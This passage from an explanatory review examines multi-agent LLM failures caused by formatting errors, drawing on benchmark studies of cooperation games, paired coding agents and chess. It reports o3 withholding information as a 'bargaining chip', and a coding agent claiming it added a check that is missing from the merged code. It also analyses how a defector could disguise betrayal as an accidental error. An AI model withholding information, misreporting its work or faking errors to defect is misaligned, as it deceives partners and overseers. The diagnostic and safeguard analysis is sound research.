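| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% | +20% |
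| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% | +1% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly matched the program when software handled the replies, so it could clearly play the game, but it did badly when its teammates depended on it to share information. In one private thought, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

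GPT-4.1 mini did badly under both kinds of automation and almost never wrote about withholding. Without automation, it submitted only 11% of the tasks for which it had every piece. Formatting errors could contribute to this, because a submission had to start with a fixed phrase and name each piece exactly. But with automatic replies, it submitted 78% of such tasks and still finished few overall, so its main problem in that version was collecting the pieces.

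Yadav and colleagues count formatting errors in submissions as incompetence, but a malformed reply would look like the agent was withholding pieces. Replies also have the most complicated format in the game. An agent has to list the pieces it is sending, then repeat each name with its value.

For o3, formatting is unlikely to be the main cause, because the bonus nearly tripled its output and a bonus wouldn't fix faulty JSON. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. It wrote almost nothing about withholding and gained little from the bonus. It also did far worse when software sent the requests than when the agents sent their own, which unwillingness doesn't obviously explain. The automatic requests may have given it more replies to write than it could handle, though the experiment didn't test this.

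Even o3's withholding may not have been entirely deliberate. The published instructions use the word "transfer" for sending information but don't specify that the sender keeps a copy. One of o3's thoughts was to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Waiting would be sensible if sending a piece meant losing it, so the failure may have been partly a mistake in reasoning about the rules.

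The count of private thoughts is also approximate because it relies on matching words. It would count "There is no reason to withhold this" as withholding. Wang's phrase parser similarly misread poker agents' responses when they mentioned an action they had rejected.

### Promised changes that never arrive

In the information game, agents could at least see which pieces had reached them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of programming agents that each added a feature to their own copy of the same software. The two could exchange messages but couldn't see each other's files, so neither could check the other's work. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features.

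GPT-5 succeeded on about 48% of the 652 tasks when one agent wrote both features, but on 28% when two agents each wrote one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 26%.

Khatua and colleagues manually assigned a main cause to each of 50 failed runs. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. Another 32% were failures of commitment, and 26% were failures of communication, such as an unanswered question.

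In one commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of a file and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agent may have forgotten the promise, changed its plan or issued a command that failed. The merge could also have removed the edit, since the researchers' software sometimes had to resolve conflicts between the two versions.

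The agent's own copy of the code would show whether the merge removed the check, and its command log would show whether it had tried to add one. Only a failed or misread edit would be an action-formatting error. The 32% also includes cases in which the agents never made a commitment specific enough to verify, so it is not an estimate of formatting errors.

The prompt may have made false reports more likely to mislead a partner. It required each agent to send a final message summarising what it had implemented, but it didn't require any evidence, such as the changed lines.

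On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result (about 83%), three agents would have succeeded 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual fall was steeper, which suggests that additional agents also made the others' work harder. However, the tasks came from only three groups of related features, so the exact figures may not hold for other projects.

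### Agents that never settle on a guess

Sometimes a team is missing an action because the agent never chose one. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found this in a game where ten agents each guess a whole number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

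Qwen3 agents often got stuck in their reasoning. In one pattern, an agent noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, found no whole number in between, and reread the instructions. It overlooked that the other agents had changed their guesses too. In other cases, an agent kept switching between searching for the midpoint and adjusting to its teammates, or tried to predict guesses it could not know.

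Riedl calls this a failure to stop reasoning rather than a reasoning error, because many agents correctly recognised that the group was swinging back and forth. That description fits less well when an agent overlooked its teammates' changes. In either case, the agent hadn't settled on a guess, so the failure isn't an action-formatting error as defined here.

A missing guess can still mislead the whole team if the harness handles it badly. Suppose the target is 54 and ten agents' guesses would have totaled 56, but one agent, which would have guessed 6, never answers. If the harness counts the missing guess as zero, the total falls to 50 and the agents are told "too low" instead of "too high". All ten may then raise their guesses when they should lower them. If the harness instead reuses that agent's previous guess of 5, the total is 55 and the feedback is still correct.

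Riedl used a similar remedy, adding a line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. This made the Qwen3 runs more reliable. Groups of Qwen3 agents then solved the task in 51% to 71% of games, depending on the rest of the prompt, which was similar to the ranges for Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Tracing a failure to an earlier error

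Researchers often classify errors in failed runs with MAST, a taxonomy introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). One of its categories, action-reasoning mismatch, applies when an agent's action doesn't follow from its reasoning, for example when the agent concludes it should run the tests but instead declares the task finished.

Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action include more than action-formatting errors. The agent may have miswritten its decision, or it may have made a last-minute choice that its reasoning didn't support. Bi and colleagues use a similar category. They have a language model compare each action with the purpose of the previous step and judge whether the action advances the task, so a foolish decision that was executed correctly could count as a mismatch. Because they classify incorrect tool calls and errors during tool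 execution separately, many ordinary formatting errors wouldn't count as mismatches.

Failed runs usually contain several errors. In the 393 MAST runs that Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, analysed, an average run had about four of 13 error categories. Their method looks for categories that make others more likely:

1. For each pair of categories, A and B, the software checks whether A usually comes first and whether B is more common in runs that contain A. The second test uses the difference P(B | A) − P(B | no A).
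2. It removes links that other links already explain.
3. For each remaining link, a language model rewrites the step where A first occurred to remove the error. The researchers then regenerate the agent's later reasoning but keep all tool results the same.
4. One language model judge confirms that A is gone, and another checks whether B still occurs. The effect of A on B is the share of successfully repaired runs in which B disappears.

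Hou and colleagues measured how often repairing one error made another disappear. If they repaired error A in 20 runs and error B disappeared from eight of them, the effect would be 0.4. In the MAST runs, repairing a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action made the agents less likely to stop too early. In a second dataset, TRAIL, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context.

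These results support the idea that errors cause other errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The test starts only with runs that contain B, so B can disappear but can't become more common. Some of these errors might disappear just because the model writes its reasoning again. Regenerating the same steps without a repair would show how often that happens.

Keeping the tool results fixed is a particular problem for formatting errors. Correcting a malformed database query would return the data, but in this test the agent would still see the old error message. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how errors spread through the agent's reasoning, so they may underestimate the benefit of fixing a call.

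They also gave language models the links to help the models find errors in failed runs. On one part of TRAIL, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for identifying error categories from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100. But the model identified both the category and location of an error only about 15% of the time. At that accuracy, people can use automatic attribution to decide where to look, but not to establish which agent caused a failure.

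### Reading an action back before committing to it

Agent teams could use read-back, the procedure in which a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can correct a mistake before the pilot acts on it. Before executing an action, the harness would show it to the agent, for example as "send the Department 8 budget, value 56, to agent 3", and prompt the agent to confirm it.

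The harness has to generate the read-back from the parser's result, because repeating the agent's original text would make a misread action look correct. A partner can use the same method for agreements by restating in its own words what each side will do. This would catch a misunderstanding but not a later command that fails, so the agent would also need to show the result after acting.

The programming study provides some qualitative evidence for this approach. In successful runs, Khatua and colleagues saw agents divide the work and explicitly confirm the division with each other. They recommend that agents paste the relevant code into their messages, specify exactly where each change will go and check that the parts fit together before declaring the work safe. However, they did not assign some teams to use these confirmations, so the confirmations may not have caused the success.

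Communication alone didn't improve the success rate, which averaged 17.1% across five models when agents could communicate and 17.6% when they couldn't. It did reduce conflicting edits for most models, but agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose incompatible values for the code.

It makes more sense to confirm only the actions that are hard to reverse than to confirm every action, which would be slow, and each confirmation could itself be malformed. If ten of a team's 100 actions are irreversible and each has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake is 9.6%. Confirmations that caught 90% of those errors would reduce it to about 1% and add ten exchanges.

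Read-back can't catch an action that an agent never writes, so the harness needs a deadline. When the deadline passes, the harness notifies the waiting teammates that the action is missing so they can ask again or reassign the work.

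## What happens when the other side is an opponent?

An opponent can win because of a formatting error that a teammate could have asked the agent to correct. In chess tests of older language models, most losses to a weak opponent came from unreadable or illegal replies rather than checkmate. In games that involve trust, other players can mistake a formatting error for bad faith, and an agent can pass off a deliberate betrayal as an error.

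### Losing without being checkmated

In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models played chess as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had up to ten exchanges to make a move and three attempts at a valid reply in each exchange. A model that exceeded either limit forfeited the game.

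Models lost far more games by forfeit than by checkmate. Of the 44 models that scored any points, the 29 without special training in reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games on average and lost 2.8% by checkmate. The 15 reasoning models forfeited 24.4% and never lost by checkmate. Another 35 models forfeited every game.

The table shows the results of four models over 30 games each. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

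| Model | Wins | Draws | Losses by checkmate | Forfeits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 48.3% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 31.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 never lost a game it finished, but it ranks below Qwen2.5-Max, which never won a game. Without the forfeited games, DeepSeek-R1 would score 79%, though that figure may be too high because the games it finished may have been the shorter or easier ones.

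Another experiment supports the idea that forfeits hid some of DeepSeek-R1's ability. DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each proposed a reply, and GPT-4.1 wrote the final one. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%, compared with 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 alone in a slightly larger set of games. GPT-4.1 scored 43.8% by itself and GPT-4.1 mini 30.4%, so DeepSeek-R1's chess probably accounts for much of the improvement.

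### Unreadable replies and illegal moves

Kolasani and colleagues analyzed 76 models and counted about 123 unreadable replies and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Unreadable replies made up 62.1% of these mistakes. The forfeits can't be divided the same way, because both kinds of mistake counted toward the same three-attempt limit.

An illegal chess move is often a reasoning error. For example, a model may fail to account for a pawn blocking its bishop and correctly write the illegal move it selected. A model makes an action-formatting error if it selects the knight move from g8 to f6 but writes `g8f5`.

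The tests in *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate how many illegal moves come from misjudging the position. Models chose a move in 1,000 positions, with and without a list of the legal moves. GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 97.5% of the time with the list and 71.6% without it. Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 96.2% to 9.8%, while o3's barely changed (99.6% and 98.0%). The models had to write a move in both tests, so the extra illegal moves without the list probably came mostly from misjudging the board or the rules. But the list also shows how to write a move, so it may have prevented some formatting errors too.

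In *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models lost through illegal moves more often in harder games. Fourteen models played tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess with the legal moves listed. A model lost if it made ten illegal moves in a row on the same turn. This never happened in tic-tac-toe and almost never in Connect Four, but it decided most of the chess games that some models played. The ratings in the table come from matches between the models, each of which started with a rating of 1000.

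| Model | Chess games lost through illegal moves | Chess rating | Connect Four rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 243 | 800 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 421 | 821 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 480 | 890 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 842 | 925 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 1041 | 907 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 1255 | 980 |
| o1-preview | 0% | 1395 | 1377 |

The paper prints loss rates such as 0.962 and 0.904 under a percentage sign, but they are almost certainly fractions. It gives Mistral's rate of illegal moves in chess as 0.632, and a model that made illegal moves on only 0.6% of turns would almost never make ten in a row.

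The four models that forfeited most also had the lowest chess ratings. Their Connect Four ratings were all within about 110 points of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but their chess ratings were 199 to 798 points below its.

Yao and colleagues conclude that illegal moves become more common as games become more complex. Forfeits followed this pattern, but half of the models made individual illegal moves more often in tic-tac-toe than in chess. Claude 3.5 Haiku made about 22 illegal moves per 100 turns in tic-tac-toe, 11 in Connect Four and two in chess. The researchers suggest that tic-tac-toe caused more trouble than Connect Four because a move requires two coordinates instead of one column number. If so, the form of the action mattered as well as the difficulty of the game.

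### Worse than random

Liu and colleagues also ran a league of more than 800 games, in which a player that moved at random earned a rating of 1524. Several models earned lower ratings even though the harness listed their legal moves. The researchers attribute these low ratings mainly to forfeits.

The lowest-rated model, Seed-Coder 8B, shows how misleading such a rating can be. It rated 1009, about 500 points below the random player. In the test of individual positions, the researchers used a chess engine to compare the winning chances after the model's move with the average for all legal moves. An illegal move counted as −100%. Seed-Coder averaged −36.1%, but 40.7% of its moves were illegal. Its legal moves must therefore have averaged

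(−36.1 + 40.7) / 0.593 ≈ +8%

The model's legal moves were slightly better than random ones. After training on chess, its moves were legal 99.5% of the time and its rating rose to 1614, although the training also improved the quality of its moves.

Qwen3 235B and GPT-4.1 are a similar case among larger models. When given a list of legal moves, the two models chose one of the engine's top three moves about equally often (24.9% and 25.9%). But 10.2% of Qwen3's moves were illegal, compared with 2.5% of GPT-4.1's, and Qwen3's rating was about 200 points lower.

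### What a ranking measures

Chess rankings commonly use the Elo system, in which a player rated *D* points above its opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player that forfeits a fifth of its games can score at most 80%, so its Elo rating can be at most about 241 points above a given opponent's, however well it plays. Forfeits also lower a strong player's rating more. At this forfeit rate, an evenly matched player drops from 50% to 40%, a loss of about 70 points, while one that would otherwise score 90% drops to 72%, a loss of about 218 points.

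Playing well also reduces the risk of a forfeit by shortening the game. A 0.5% risk per turn adds up to about 10% over 20 turns but 39% over 100. Against the random opponent, o3 at medium effort needed about 20 turns to win, whereas Qwen2.5-Max played nearly 100 turns per game without winning any.

There is a good case for counting forfeits as part of skill. Someone who deploys an agent gets the result of the whole system, so a strong move has no value if the agent can't submit it. Human chess players also lose on time in winning positions. Kolasani and colleagues set out to test both reasoning and instruction following, so a combined score is reasonable.

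But the score can't show which model reasons better about chess, and a different harness could reverse the order. The harness can change the result even without forfeits. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% in the ordinary setup without forfeiting any games, and 96.7% when the prompt gave it the board and the legal moves and it only had to make a move. The simpler task must therefore have improved its play.

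The scoring of missing replies also affects results. In games against a chess engine, o4-mini at high effort sometimes exceeded the time limit. The paper describes these games as losses, but its results by engine level appear to leave them out. Against the engine's weakest level, the model scored 61.1% over the 27 games that did not time out. Counting the six timeouts as losses would reduce its score to 50%.

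Jain and Kumar (2026) score rule-following and strategy separately in *LUDOBENCH*. They gave six models 480 positions from the board game Ludo and recorded every invalid answer before replacing it with a random legal move. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat gave invalid answers less than 1% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B did so about 40% of the time. Yet a program that searches several moves ahead agreed with each model in only 40% to 46% of positions. The models had to work out the legal moves themselves, so the invalid answers include reasoning errors as well as formatting errors.

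The chess results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the best of these, o3 and o4-mini, forfeited no games against the random opponent. Current frontier models would probably forfeit rarely under the same rules, but these studies didn't include them.

### Accident or bad faith?

A forfeit in chess has an obvious winner and loser, but when an agent breaks an agreement, the other side also has to decide whether the agent did so on purpose.

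Suppose an agent believes there is a 10% chance that its partner is acting in bad faith. A bad-faith partner breaks agreements 30% of the time, while an honest one does so by accident 2% of the time. After one broken agreement, the probability of bad faith is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 62.5%

If honest partners make errors 10% of the time, the same evidence raises the probability to only 25%. The table extends the calculation to longer histories, assuming errors are independent.

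| What the agent has seen | Probability of bad faith, 2% honest errors | Probability of bad faith, 10% honest errors |
|---|---|---|
| One broken agreement | 62.5% | 25% |
| Two in a row | 96% | 50% |
| Three in a row | 99.7% | 75% |
| Ten kept agreements, then one broken | 5% | 3% |

A high error rate makes deliberate defection easier to hide. If a defector breaks agreements exactly as often as honest agents do by accident, counting broken agreements can't expose it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each unpunished defection against a cooperator gives the defector 2 extra points and takes 3 from the partner. Over 100 rounds, a defector could gain about 20 points this way if honest agents err 10% of the time, but only 4 if they err 2% of the time. Strategies that forgive accidents also forgive some of these defections.

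An agent may also punish an honest partner, because repeated errors from a broken schema look deliberate. If it expects independent errors at a 2% rate, three in a row will make it almost certain of bad faith. An error in the first round is much more damaging than one after ten kept agreements. A patient defector can exploit this by cooperating first, as one team in the *MINDGAMES* competition told its model to do.

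A false record of betrayal could also influence later decisions. Jain and Kumar gave models identical Ludo positions with either a neutral history or one describing a grudge, and the grudge history measurably changed the models' moves.

### Logs and neutral defaults

A log of the raw replies can show that a reply was unreadable or that the parser misread it. A neutral referee could check the log without showing either side the other's private reasoning. This would clear many honest agents, but a defector could fake an error. It could state that it will cooperate and then submit a defection, or send an unreadable reply on purpose if the fallback rule selects the action it wants.

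A more informative check is whether an agent's formatting errors depend on what it could gain from them. Accidental errors should be about as common when they hurt the agent as when they help it. The referee needs to compare the rates of unreadable replies, not the resulting actions, because a harness that defaults to defection turns even an accidental error into a defection. The test isn't conclusive, since difficult or high-stakes turns may also lead to longer reasoning and more truncated replies.

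The fallback rule removes the incentive to fake an error if a failed reply never scores higher than a valid one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defaulting to cooperation achieves this within a round, because a player always scores more by defecting. Defaulting to defection lets an agent defect and pass it off as an error. Cancelling the round lets an agent escape a loss, which is a good reason for chess contests to use forfeits instead.

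A retry helps honest agents and makes the remaining failures stronger evidence of bad faith. If it cuts honest agents' error rate from 10% to 1% without affecting deliberate violations, the probability of bad faith after one broken agreement is 77% instead of 25%.

### One defector in a group of four

In computing, a Byzantine fault occurs when part of a system behaves arbitrarily, through malfunction or malice. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tests deliberate betrayal in a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose the stag get nothing and those who chose the hare get 3 points each. Before choosing, each player sends the others a one-word message, which isn't binding.

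The adversaries were simple scripts. A "hard" adversary always announced "stag" but hunted the hare, while a "soft" one betrayed the group half the time. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds. The last two columns of the table exclude the adversaries.

| Condition | Rounds in which all four chose stag | Stag choices | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 77% | 89% | 8.0 |
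| One soft adversary | 12% | 61% | 2.4 |
| One hard adversary | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Two hard adversaries | 0% | 43% | 1.7 |

The rules guarantee the two zeros, since one hare hunter is enough to prevent full cooperation. With one hard adversary, the share of other players choosing the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched to the hare permanently, while Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B usually didn't. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for the others.

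Switching to the hare is the right response to an adversary that always defects, but not necessarily to one that defects half the time. If the other two players kept choosing the stag, joining them would earn an average of 5 points against the soft adversary, compared with a guaranteed 3 for the hare. The players averaged 2.4, so they would have done better if they had all kept choosing the stag or all switched to the hare. After a single defection, they couldn't know which kind of adversary they faced, or whether a player had made an error.

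Action-formatting errors may have occurred in 29 of 12,600 decisions (0.2%), where a player's reasoning stated one choice and its action field contained the other. For example, DeepSeek-V3 concluded that the stag was the safest choice but submitted the hare. The paper suggests an internal conflict between cooperation and defection, but an action-formatting error would look the same. At this rate, a five-round game with four language models has about a 4.5% chance of containing at least one mismatch. If one player chose the hare unintentionally, the other three would lose 10 points each, which could make some of them defect permanently.

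The study's harness never guesses an action from keywords, so it couldn't record a betrayal just because a player mentioned the hare. If a reply was unreadable, the harness asked once more, with a reminder of the schema. If the second reply also failed, it flagged the failure and excluded the round from the statistics. But excluding a round doesn't undo its effect on later play, and the paper doesn't specify what the other players saw after a failure.

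Another experiment restricted who could see whose messages. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central player saw everyone's messages and the others saw only the central player's. With no adversary, the share of rounds in which all four players chose the stag depended heavily on whether the prompt mentioned these limits.

| Who saw the messages | Prompt described the visibility | Prompt didn't mention it |
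|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The paper concludes that cooperation broke down because players knew some messages were hidden, not because they lacked the information. But the prompts also differed in other ways: the one that described message visibility asked players to consider whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other left out the number of players. The two versions produced different results (70% and 100%) even when everyone could see every message, so the wording affected the results.

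When the prompt described the star's limits, players chose the stag 24% of the time without an adversary. With a hard adversary in the centre, the others chose it 13% of the time, but an adversary on the outside made no clear difference (28%). The effect of the wording also suggests that telling agents some recorded actions may be accidental could make cautious agents less willing to cooperate, though it could also prevent unjustified retaliation.

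### Can an opponent cause errors?

An opponent's moves and messages become part of the other agent's prompt, so they could affect how often that agent produces invalid replies. None of the studies in this section tests whether an opponent can deliberately raise its target's error rate. The adversaries in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* misled the other players about their intentions but didn't try to make them produce invalid replies.

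Kolasani and colleagues suspect that some chess positions made OpenAI's reasoning models more likely to time out. At high effort, o4-mini timed out in 6 of 33 games against the engine's weakest level and 8 of 30 against the next level. That difference could easily be chance, and the engine was playing only to win, not to cause timeouts. Contest organisers could look for a deliberate effect by comparing each model's error rate across opponents. If models fail unusually often against one opponent, organisers could review those games before awarding it the wins.
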